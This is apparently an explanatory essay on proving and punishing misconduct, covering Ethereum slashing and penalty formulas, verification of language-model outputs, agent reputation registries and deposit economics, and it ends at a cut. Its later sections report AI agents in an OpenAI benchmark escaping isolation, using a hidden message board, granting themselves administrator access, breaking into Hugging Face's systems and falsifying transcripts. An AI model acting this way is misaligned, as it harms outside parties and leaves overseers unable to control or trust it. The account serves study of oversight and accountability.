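Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised and say they are not trying to develop a usable attack. In their model, transactions are free, locking up money has no cost, and blocks always appear in time for the members to withdraw. The coalition must also be larger than a fork alone requires. The model also leaves out a fall in the coin's price, which could cost the attackers more than they gain if they still hold coins when the news spreads.

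Their result is compatible with the protocol that Budish and colleagues designed because of the size of the coalition. That protocol can collect the penalty from attackers with less than two thirds of the deposits, because honest participants still hold a majority once it has removed the proven culprits. In the group of ten, it can penalize up to six liars, but a seventh would give the coalition a quorum of its own. Budish and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol can do better unless fewer silent participants can stop it. For example, a group that only needs to keep running when attackers hold up to 20% of its voting power can guarantee collection from attackers with just under 80%.

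Against a larger coalition, a penalty needs an enforcer that the culprits do not control. Chung and Liu-Zhang point out that ordinary collateral works because the bank, not the borrower, seizes it. They distinguish automatic slashing, in which the protocol turns evidence into a penalty, from social slashing, which relies on a vote of the wider community, a new branch that users adopt, or a court. They leave social slashing out of their model but suggest that it may be the only effective response to their attack.

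Another blockchain can sometimes hold the deposits in place of a bank. EigenLayer lets people who have deposits on Ethereum also pledge them to smaller services. In Kannan and Deb's example, participants with 10% of all ether, Ethereum's currency, run a smaller chain. If they all collude, they control that chain completely, but the penalty takes effect on Ethereum, where they are a small minority. This works only for misconduct that Ethereum can verify from the evidence, such as double voting. It also leaves open who would punish a coalition that controlled Ethereum itself.

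Users could then move to a branch on which the culprits have lost their deposits, but they would have to notice the attack, agree that it happened and choose the same branch. A long withdrawal delay gives users time to do this while the deposits are still locked, but a delay of five hours would leave very little. Once the culprits have sold their coins, a new branch can no longer take anything from them, though a court still could if it can find out who held the keys.

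## Whom slashing has punished, 2019 to 2026

Ethereum has never slashed anyone for a deliberate fork. Almost all the operators it has punished seem to have run the same signing key on two machines by mistake.

Slashing began on a smaller scale with the Cosmos Hub, which launched in March 2019 on a version of Tendermint. If a participant double-signs, the Hub takes 5% of the coins backing it, including coins other people have lent it, and permanently bars its key. Networks in the Cosmos family also penalize participants for missing blocks, though only mildly. On one of them, Saga, a participant that misses half of 17,280 blocks has to sit out for ten minutes. The operator kjnodes counted six penalties for missed blocks on Saga up to March 2026, worth a total of about $160, and none for double-signing.

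Ethereum, whose deposits date from 2020, has a much longer record. An Ethereum validator is a voting key with a deposit, and one operator may run thousands. Rated's *Slashings*, a running tally, listed 573 slashed validators in early June 2026. The penalties occurred on 151 days, and the largest incident involved 77 validators.

| Size of operator | Slashed since 2020 | June 2024 to June 2025 | June 2025 to June 2026 |
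|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 validators | 243 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 to 100 | 23 | 0 | 9 |
| Solo operators | 227 | 36 | 26 |
| Total | 573 | 50 | 92 |

Two companies, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse, account for 207 of the 573 slashed validators. The total equals about 0.07% of the 814,041 validators that were active on 3 November 2026, according to *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026). But the active count excludes the many validators that have left since 2020. Serial numbers on the explorer BeaconScan imply that more than 2.18 million have registered, so slashing has hit about one in 3,800.

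*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) examined the first 248 slashings, up to May 2023. Of these, 230 were for conflicting votes and 18 were for proposing two blocks at the same height, an offence Ethereum adds to Casper's two rules. In 81% of cases, someone caught the offence within ten slots, or two minutes.

Few offenders seem to escape punishment. *Don't Trust, Verify* traced every apparent case of an unpunished offense on the explorer Beaconcha.in to errors in the explorer's data, which had suggested that more than 75% of punishable acts went unpunished. Chung and Liu-Zhang question whether penalties can be collected from coalitions that control the record, but no such coalition appears among these cases.

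### What a mistake costs

Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification for an upgrade that took effect in May 2025, sets the current penalties. An upgrade in December 2025 left them unchanged, and the next one had no date for the main network as of late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

Let *B* be the validator's deposit, *T* the total of all active deposits, and *S* the deposits slashed from 18 days before the offender's slashing to 18 days after it. The penalty has three parts:

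1. The validator loses *B*/4096 as soon as a block includes the evidence, and the network begins to remove it.
2. About 18 days later, it loses *B* × min(3*S*, *T*)/*T*. This is the correlated penalty, which grows when many validators offend together.
3. For about 36 days, it also loses what an absent validator would lose, even if it keeps voting.

On 3 November 2026, *T* was 44.2 million ether (ETH). A validator with 32 ETH that offended alone would lose 0.0078 ETH in the first part, 0.00007 ETH in the second and about 0.05 ETH in the third. The total is about 0.058 ETH, or less than 0.2% of its deposit. If validators with a third of all deposits offend together, 3*S* equals *T* and the second part takes their entire deposits.

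| Deposits slashed in the same period | Correlated penalty for a validator with 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| Only its own | 0.00007 ETH |
| 77 validators with 32 ETH each | 0.005 ETH |
| 1% of all deposits | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% of all deposits | 9.6 ETH |
| A third or more | 32 ETH |

A fork would therefore cost those responsible at least 14.7 million ETH, if the network can collect the penalty. Causing one might not take many keys. Since the Electra upgrade, one validator can hold up to 2,048 ETH, and the 7,647 largest validators, fewer than 1% of the total, hold more than a third of all deposits.

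The first part of the penalty used to be much larger. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* gives it as 0.25 ETH at launch, then 0.5 and then 1 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH. eth2book.info's *Slashing* called it "unduly harsh" because in practice it fell on small operators who had misconfigured their machines. At the old rate of 1/32, a validator with 2,048 ETH would have lost 64 ETH for a single mistake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* argued that this risk would discourage operators from merging small validators into large ones, which the upgrade was meant to encourage.

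Before Electra, the network also rounded the correlated penalty down to a whole number of ETH, so small groups of slashed validators paid no correlated penalty. Kiln's *Modelling correlated slashing risks on Ethereum* notes that even a group of 75 was too small to incur one.

Under Electra, whoever proposes the block containing the evidence receives *B*/4096, which equals the first part of the penalty. As a side effect, an operator with several validators can recover that part by reporting one of them in a block proposed by another of them, though it still pays the other two parts.

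### One key on two machines

According to eth2book.info, every slashing but one appears to have happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines at once, perhaps to stay online if one failed. The site gives no case-by-case breakdown, so "nearly all" is safer than an exact share.

In a typical case, on 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to Ankr, a commercial validator operator. Ankr used SSV, which splits each validator's work among several operators to reduce the risk of double-signing. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that Ankr accidentally started a second copy of the validators outside SSV during maintenance. SSV could not stop that copy from voting. Ankr shut down the affected operators within half an hour of the first alert, but the contradictory votes were already public.

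About an hour and a half earlier, another validator using SSV had also signed two conflicting votes. SSV Labs found only one of them in its logs and concluded that the other came from outside its system, but had not yet established how. SSV Labs has an obvious interest in that conclusion. In *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), EthStaker also blamed operators rather than software, but that notice links to the same post-mortem.

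Validators normally avoid such accidents by keeping a record of what they have signed. Losing that record is dangerous because an honest validator may then vote again. Mallick and Chebolu show that saving each vote permanently before releasing the signature is enough to prevent this. A crash during saving does no harm because nobody has received the vote yet, and the record survives any crash after the signature is released.

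This does not help when two machines hold the same key, since each checks only its own record. They would need a shared record that neither can roll back. A backup machine can therefore make an operator more likely to stay online but also to lose its deposit.

The one deliberate offence eth2book.info mentions was an attack on a relay, a service that hides a block's contents until the proposer has signed for it. In April 2023, a proposer signed an invalid block, which tricked the relay into revealing the transactions. The proposer then signed a second block that exploited them to take money from automated traders. US prosecutors later put the theft at about $25 million. Slashing cost the proposer little more than 1 ETH, then worth roughly $2,000, because the formula sets a small penalty for anyone who offends alone, on the assumption that they were probably careless.

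### Cheaper mistakes, but not many more

Electra cut the cost of an isolated offence by about 95%. If the old penalty had been deterring many would-be double-signers, the number of slashings should have risen. Slashings rose from 50 in the year to June 2025 to 92 in the following year, but 39 of the 92 came from Ankr's accident. Excluding those, there were 53, close to the previous year's total.

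This is weak evidence about deterrence because operators don't decide to have accidents, although a heavy penalty may make them more careful. It is even weaker evidence about attackers, because Electra left the penalty for a mass offence at the whole deposit, and nobody has yet paid it on the main network. A fork today would require about 6,000 times the deposits of 77 ordinary validators.

The lack of forks doesn't prove that slashing deters them. Controlling a third of the deposits is expensive, accomplices are hard to find, and people who hold that much ether have other reasons not to damage Ethereum. Solana has historically relied on social slashing instead of automatic penalties and has never slashed a validator, according to Helius, a Solana infrastructure company. If Solana's validators behaved well without an automatic penalty, Ethereum's might have too, but the two networks differ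 in too many ways to isolate the effect of slashing.

### Honest operators on the wrong branch

A software fault can expose far more honest operators to slashing than a duplicated key can. On 24 February 2025, developers activated the upgrade containing Electra on Holesky, a public test network whose coins have no value. Three of the main programs that validators use to check transactions, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for the contract that receives deposits, so they accepted an invalid block. Most validators voted for the branch containing that block, and a checkpoint on the branch became justified.

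Even after the programs were fixed, Casper's second rule kept some validators from returning safely. In the notation of the earlier example, the validators had voted R→A1, and some had then used the bad checkpoint A1 as a source by voting A1→A2. To support the valid branch, those validators now had to sign a vote such as R→B3, which surrounds A1→A2. Participants 4 to 7 were convicted for signing the same pair of votes. A validator in this position could either stay silent and slowly lose its deposit for absence, or help repair the network and be provably guilty.

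The record that normally protects validators from slashing stopped them from signing the votes that the valid branch needed. On 28 February, developers asked operators to switch off this protection at the same time, hoping that enough votes would arrive together to finalize a checkpoint. The attempt failed, and the contradictory votes exposed validators to slashing. The valid branch began finalizing checkpoints again only on 10 March, after more validators had returned and penalties had reduced the deposits, and therefore the voting weight, of those still absent. By then, so many validators were waiting to leave that the queue would have taken about a year to clear. Developers opened a new test network, Hoodi, to finish their tests.

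Operators on Holesky could incriminate themselves without losing money because their coins were worthless. On the main network, if validators with a third of all deposits switched back in this way, each could lose its entire deposit to the correlated penalty. The penalty formula is based on the assumption that a large group indicates an attack, but a widespread bug can also produce a large group.

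The fault threshold has the same weakness. The group of ten is safe from a bug only if no more than three members run the affected program. Spreading validators across independently written programs reduces this risk, but copies of a single AI model might all fail together.

### Cancelling a penalty

A proof of guilt cannot show whether a bug or an attack caused the offence, so people have to decide when to be lenient. Polkadot, another proof-of-stake network, delays each slash so that its governance process has time to cancel it. It also adjusts the penalty to the offence, from 0.01% to 100% of the stake, according to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*. Confiscated coins now go to a permanent account that Polkadot introduced in March 2026.

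Ethereum has no such procedure. It destroys the coins it confiscates, apart from the proposer's reward, so compensating the victims of a bug would require operators to adopt new rules that create ether for them. Operators might well agree to that after a failure like Holesky's, when everyone could inspect the faulty code. But attackers could also claim to be victims of a bug, and the more readily a network refunds penalties, the less those penalties deter attacks.

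## What can be proved against an AI agent, 2025 to 2026

A proof of guilt works as well against an AI agent as against a server, because it depends only on what a key has signed. But an agent can do a lot of damage without signing two conflicting votes. Suppose the ten participants are agents that approve payments for a group of companies. Participant 4 could misbehave in three ways:

1. It signs votes for two payments that spend the same money. These contradictory votes prove its guilt, as in the one-round fork.
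2. It gives a false report of a computation. The companies pay for a large model to check each invoice, but participant 4's operator runs a cheaper model and signs the results as if they came from the large one. The signature proves who made the report. To find out whether the report is true, somebody has to check the computation.
3. It sends harmful or deceptive content. It runs the right model and signs a single, consistent message that persuades the others to pay a fraudulent invoice. The signature proves who sent the message, but only evidence about the invoice can show that the message is false.

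Accountable protocols identify agents that cast contradictory votes. PeerReview can also expose some false reports by replaying a program, but replay works poorly for language models. A signature on a message is not evidence that its content is harmful.

### Agents that fail to agree

Contradictory votes matter only if agents vote, and language models are unreliable voters. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested groups of agents on a simple agreement game. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents end up with the same number and one of them started with it. No agent gains more from one number than from another.

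Without malicious agents, an ordinary program could solve this in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number, but the language models often failed.

| Runs without malicious agents | Share that reached a valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All 600 runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible malicious agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention them | 75.4% |
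| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

Both models are small, and the larger one did much better, so these rates are a poor guide to the models that companies now use as agents. Mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the success rate even though there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones. Even one made agreement much rarer. Groups usually failed by running out of time, and rarely by agreeing on an invalid result. The malicious agents succeeded by keeping the honest agents from settling on a number. They could not block the end of the game with their votes, because even in a group of twelve, the eight honest agents had the two thirds needed to end it.

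Such a stall leaves little evidence. The rules of the experiment required malicious agents to send everyone the same message, so they could not equivocate. They could propose unhelpful numbers and vote to continue, but so could honest agents. Signatures on every message would only have shown who sent which permitted message. A stall was also poor evidence that a malicious agent was present, since more than half of the runs without one also failed. Lewis-Pye and colleagues' method for blaming silent participants would not help either, because it relies on honest participants making progress when the network works properly.

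One remedy is to let the agents judge proposals and leave the counting to ordinary software. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes such a system, DecentLLMs. In some earlier systems, one leader proposed an answer and the other agents voted on it. A malicious leader could force the group to start again, and a majority could approve a mediocre answer when better ones were available. In DecentLLMs, "worker" agents answer the same question independently, and "evaluator" agents score every answer on five criteria. The software ensures that all evaluators receive the same scores, combines them and selects the answer with the best combined score.

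It combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 16, 17 and 18 points and two dishonest ones give it 0, the average is about 10 but the median is 16. A dishonest minority can shift the result a little but can't pull it below every honest score.

DecentLLMs outvotes dishonest evaluators without proving them guilty. It records the signed answers and scores on a blockchain, and Jo and Park suggest using these records later to change the group's membership. If the rules allowed a worker only one answer per question, two different signed answers to the same question could prove that it broke them. A score of 0 for a good answer is much weaker evidence against an evaluator, because an honest model may also misjudge an answer.

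### Checking what a model computed

An auditor could try to catch a false report of a computation by rerunning the computation, as PeerReview does. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random using these probabilities. Rerunning the same model on the same input will therefore probably produce different text. Recording the seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, and reusing it in the replay removes this source of variation.

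Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order of additions inside a model can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. So an auditor who demanded identical text would sometimes convict an honest operator.

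The auditor can avoid this by checking the existing text instead of generating it again. A model can process a finished text in one pass, which is much faster than producing it token by token. In *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025), the operator supplies a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor recomputes these values and accepts small differences. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and never flagged an honest run.

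A dishonest operator can still write the text with a cheap model and then pass it through the expensive one to obtain a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the expensive model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

*DiFR*, by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), checks the model's choice of words. The operator and the auditor use the same random seed, so the auditor can predict most tokens and measure how far the operator's text departs from the predictions. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between a standard model and a cheaper-to-run version compressed to 4-bit numbers.

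The result is a score, so the auditor must decide how large a departure to tolerate. Suppose the cut-off wrongly flags one honest text in 10,000. An honest agent that writes 100,000 texts a year would then face about ten false accusations. The auditor could wait for repeated failures before accusing anyone, but might then miss an operator who cheats only occasionally, a trade-off that doesn't arise when proving a double vote.

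Refereed delegation can produce stronger evidence. A client gives the same job to several operators, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and recomputes only that step. If each comparison halves the number of steps left to search, finding one step in a million takes about 20 comparisons. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one operator is honest.

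*Verde*, by Arun and colleagues (2025), adapts this idea to machine learning. Honest operators must get exactly the same numbers, so Verde includes a software library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations across different chips. The client must still pay for the same work at least twice. If one party runs all the operators under different names, they can all give the same wrong answer without triggering a dispute.

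These methods can give good evidence that a given model produced a given text from a given input, but not that the input was true or the text harmless. For example, if an agent reports that a program passed its tests, the test results reached the model as ordinary input, so checking them requires a record from the machine that ran the tests.

Even a perfect check of the computation can miss serious misconduct. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems while running the models OpenAI had chosen to test, so an auditor would have confirmed that the right models were running.

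### Identifying the operator

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of them reached the internet on 8 July and began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

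Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on a computing environment the agents had used, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could use without such restrictions.

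These logs could show what the agents did, but identifying who operated them required records from both companies. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The activity at first seemed unrelated to the break-in, but investigators followed it to an outside storage account where agents had left files, including Hugging Face credentials.

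OpenAI reported these credentials to Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. The matching credentials meant that both companies might be investigating the same incident, and the other two matches made this much more likely. The evidence was convincing because the companies had collected it separately, though it was not a mathematical proof like a double vote.

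OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out. Tom's Hardware reports that ten days passed before OpenAI told Hugging Face.

OpenAI had earlier evidence but did not act on it effectively. On 27 June, another alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had given themselves administrator access to the store. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses, but resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports the company's admission that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

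### Tracing individual agents

The agents were known to be OpenAI's, but that did not show which of them had taken part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated this during six days at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

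Their evidence was two sets of records that OpenAI held and supplied. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, of which most were fragments of files and roughly 63,000 were ordinary messages. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

The agents chose their own names on the board, so a name did not prove who had posted a message. An earlier version of the package store would not have proved it either, because OpenAI had given many agents the same login. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for the action that posted each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action for 93 and probably the right agent for another six. They concluded from this that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

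The count of 700 attackers is less certain because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could check only a small part by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents had carried out the attack. It made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but could not rule that out.

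The investigation also depended on OpenAI to select the right records. At first, the investigators received about 80 transcripts. By early August they had about 285, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The nearly complete set arrived on 15 August, after the investigators asked for a broader and more transparent search. They published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

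Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, just over 7% of the total, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted. The data covered slightly more than 90% of activity on the board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest error was about nine hours.

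Some agents introduced their own signatures on 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the messages on the board. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but no authority had checked who that was. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

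The transcripts revealed more about motives. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to find out how the benchmark scored them, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators caution that the two motives were often hard to separate.

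Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". A comment like this is at least some evidence that the agent acted deliberately, which a double vote cannot show about its signer. But a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour. Outsiders also can't check these transcripts with a public key, so they have to trust OpenAI's records and the three people who examined them.

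### Copies of one model

About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack. That is far more than the one third that agreement protocols can usually tolerate, and slightly more than the five ninths that a large group can recover from after one fork. The agents were not running an agreement protocol, so this shows only that a group can contain many more misbehaving agents than such a protocol allows.

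The percentage also depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had started tens of thousands, so 700 is less than 4% of the total. But most of the others did not use the board, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

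A low fault threshold is reassuring only if participants tend to fail independently. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model are likely to respond alike in similar situations, and these shared many circumstances. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be exploited in the required way. The attackers also read the same messages and could use each other's discoveries.

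OpenAI reports another shared cause. It had trained the research model to persist with difficult tasks and collaborate with other agents, and some of that training took place while agents were already using an unauthorised message board. The incident doesn't show how much each factor contributed, but any of them could make many agents fail together.

Suppose the group of ten tolerates three faults and each model has a 5% chance of failing on a given task. If all copies of a model fail together but different models fail independently, the mix of models in the group can greatly change the chance of exceeding the fault threshold.

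| Members of the group | Chance that more than three fail |
|---|---|
| Ten different models | 0.1% |
| Four models with 3, 3, 2 and 2 copies | 1.4% |
| Two models with five copies each | 9.8% |
| One model with ten copies | 5.0% |

Two models are worse than one here because the failure of either is enough to exceed the threshold. Mixing models is safer than using one only if no model holds more than three of the ten places and the models fail more or less independently. Independence is doubtful if the models come from the same company. In July, agents based on two different OpenAI models joined the same attack. Jo and Park's experiments used evaluators from several developers, which should reduce this risk, but such models may still have learned similar mistakes from similar data.

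Copies of a model also make poor witnesses for one another. PeerReview's one-in-ten-billion chance that ten witnesses are all faulty applies only if they fail independently. If the ten witnesses are copies that all misjudge the same tenth of cases, the chance that all ten are wrong about a case is one in ten.

However, copies can be easier to stop than independent culprits. The eleven agents that the investigators' AI classifier identified as the main coordinators had all stopped running by early on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI realised its agents were involved. Excluding them individually would have achieved nothing. OpenAI instead reported shutting down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It could do this without knowing which 700 agents were guilty because it controlled every copy. If ten companies had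 each held a copy, all ten would have had to agree to stop.

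## Identities and deposits for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

When no single company controls every copy of a model, the operator of a banned agent can start an equally capable copy with a new key. The operator loses only what was tied to the old key, such as a good record, a deposit or its own legal name.

### A public register of agents

ERC-8004, a proposed standard from August 2025, gives agents a public record that others can check before paying an agent they don't know. It consists of three registries, which are programs on a blockchain. The Identity Registry issues each agent a numbered token, and the token can point to a file describing the agent and its services. The Reputation Registry collects reviews, each a number with labels such as "uptime". The Validation Registry would hold the results of independent checks on agents' work. Anyone can register any number of agents, and owners can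 transfer the tokens, so someone can acquire a good record without having earned it.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents and found no working Validation Registry.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
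| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Accounts that wrote reviews | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged accounts | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% don't point to any file. The second row covers services that agents declare, so the share that actually work may be lower, even though the study's abstract calls these services "live".

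The Reputation Registry stops an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the owner can review it from another account. Reviewers don't need to have bought anything, and at least 98.7% of reviews on each chain came without proof of payment or a link to a task. For the median agent, one top score can lift the average past 90 out of 100. The registry also includes scores of almost any size in its own average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

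Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers under common control by tracing which account had first sent each reviewer the currency needed to pay network fees. If account X first funded Y, and Y first funded Z, the method groups Y and Z together, even if the payments were on different blockchains. It does not count smart contracts as funders. A shared funder suggests common control but does not prove it, because an exchange or a company may fund accounts for many unrelated customers. However, the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which is further evidence of common control.

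Among agents with reviews from both flagged and unflagged accounts, the flagged reviews had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Little money depended on these scores. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received about $0.70. That is still 259 times the cost of a false review, but such small payments give little indication of how well the registry would work with larger sums.

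### One profitable betrayal

Honest reviews might not be enough to stop agents from cheating, because an agent with a good record can also gain more by cheating. In Friedman and Resnick's model of cheap pseudonyms, a cheat gains the same amount whatever its record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) instead treats reputation as capital that brings in business, so the possible gain from cheating grows with reputation.

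In each period of the model, an agent or its operator chooses between honest work and betrayal. Honest work earns a fee on the business the agent handles, and the operator can spend money on quality to improve later scores. Betrayal yields a much larger share of that business at once, but the betrayer then pays to re-enter the market under a new name that attracts little business.

The comparison is simplest if reputation changes so slowly that an honest agent's business stays constant. Let *v* be the business it handles per period, *f* the fee rate, *θ* the share it can steal, and *β* the value today of a dollar earned one period ahead. Re-entry costs *R*, and a new name attracts business of *v*₀. If a betrayer would work honestly after re-entry, reputation alone keeps the agent honest when

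*fv*/(1 − *β*) ≥ *θv* − *R* + *βfv*₀/(1 − *β*)

The left side is the value of working honestly indefinitely. The right side is the stolen money, minus the cost of re-entry, plus the earnings under the new name.

With parameter values from the paper's numerical examples, an agent that handles $1,000 per period can earn a 6% fee or steal 70%. A dollar loses 10% of its value for each period it is delayed. Re-entering under a new name costs $50, and the new name attracts $10 of business per period. Honest work is worth $60 ÷ 0.1 = $600. Stealing and re-entering is worth $700 − $50 + $5.40 = $655.40, where $5.40 is the present value of fees earned under the new name, so reputation alone does not deter theft.

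An agent handling less than about $446 per period would stay honest, because the fixed cost of re-entry would exceed its gain from betrayal. An agent with a better reputation is more tempted, and so more likely, to betray its customers whenever *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*), which is 0.6 in this example.

Suppose the agent must also lock up a deposit equal to 10% of the business it handles, and loses the deposit if it betrays a customer. Locking up the money costs the operator 3% of the deposit per period, so honest work now earns $57 per period, or $570 in total. The payoff from betrayal falls further, to about $555, so honesty becomes the better choice.

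| | Honest work | Betrayal, then a new name | Betrayal, then leaving the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | $600 | $655 | $700 |
| 10% deposit | $570 | $555 | $600 |
| 15% deposit | $555 | $505 | $550 |

The last column goes beyond the model, in which every betrayer pays to re-enter. At these prices, a new name costs $50 and earns only about $5, so an operator would do better to take the money and leave. A 15% deposit would prevent that, but a 10% deposit would not.

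The larger deposit also costs an honest operator $45. Gatta and colleagues prove that agents that always work honestly never spend more on quality when the deposit is larger, and may spend less, because future business is worth less to them. Their proof that a larger deposit cannot turn an honest agent into a betrayer assumes that each dollar locked up costs the operator less per period than the fee on a dollar of business. They leave more expensive deposits to future work.

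Banning a culprit's name has some value even when a new name is easy to get, because the culprit has to start again without its record. If it keeps the old name with a lower score, it may still benefit from its long record, which makes betrayal more attractive.

### When a cheat may go undetected

The model assumes that every betrayer loses the deposit. That suits a double vote, but a subtly falsified piece of work may go unnoticed. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, a design for a blockchain-based economy of agents with different owners, calculate how much larger the deposit must then be:

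required deposit = gain from cheating ÷ (chance of detection × share of deposit confiscated)

In their main case, Ruan and Zhang have three agents perform the same task and let a majority decide whether to accept the result. They assume that each agent has a 12% chance of being willing to collude and that each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation.

| Colluders among the three | Probability | Chance of detection |
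|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 87.5% |
| One | 27.9% | 75% |
| Two or three | 4.0% | 0 |

The overall chance of detection is 80.5%. If a detected cheat loses a third of its deposit, the deposit must be about 3.76 times the possible gain, or about $376,000 for a $100,000 task. Confiscating the whole deposit would reduce that to about $124,000, so partial confiscation accounts for most of the amount by which the deposit exceeds the gain.

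If the honest checkers always notice or miss the same things, as copies of one model might, detection falls to 48% and the required deposit rises to about $631,000. When the checkers are independent, using five agents instead of three lowers the deposit to about $324,000, but the client pays for two more runs. No deposit can deter cheating that none of the checks can detect.

These figures are more an illustration of the formula than a price, because the 12% and 50% are assumed, not measured. The prototype's smallest deposits would deter an agent only if it stood to gain about ten cents or less from misbehaving.

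An honest agent gets its deposit back, so Ruan and Zhang put its cost at the interest lost while the money is locked up, which is about $52 for $376,000 held for a day at 5% a year. Their formula leaves out wrongful convictions, each of which would cost an honest operator about $124,000. If one honest task in 1,000 led to a wrongful conviction, these convictions would cost an average of $124 per task, more than twice the interest.

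### Limiting what a stranger can take

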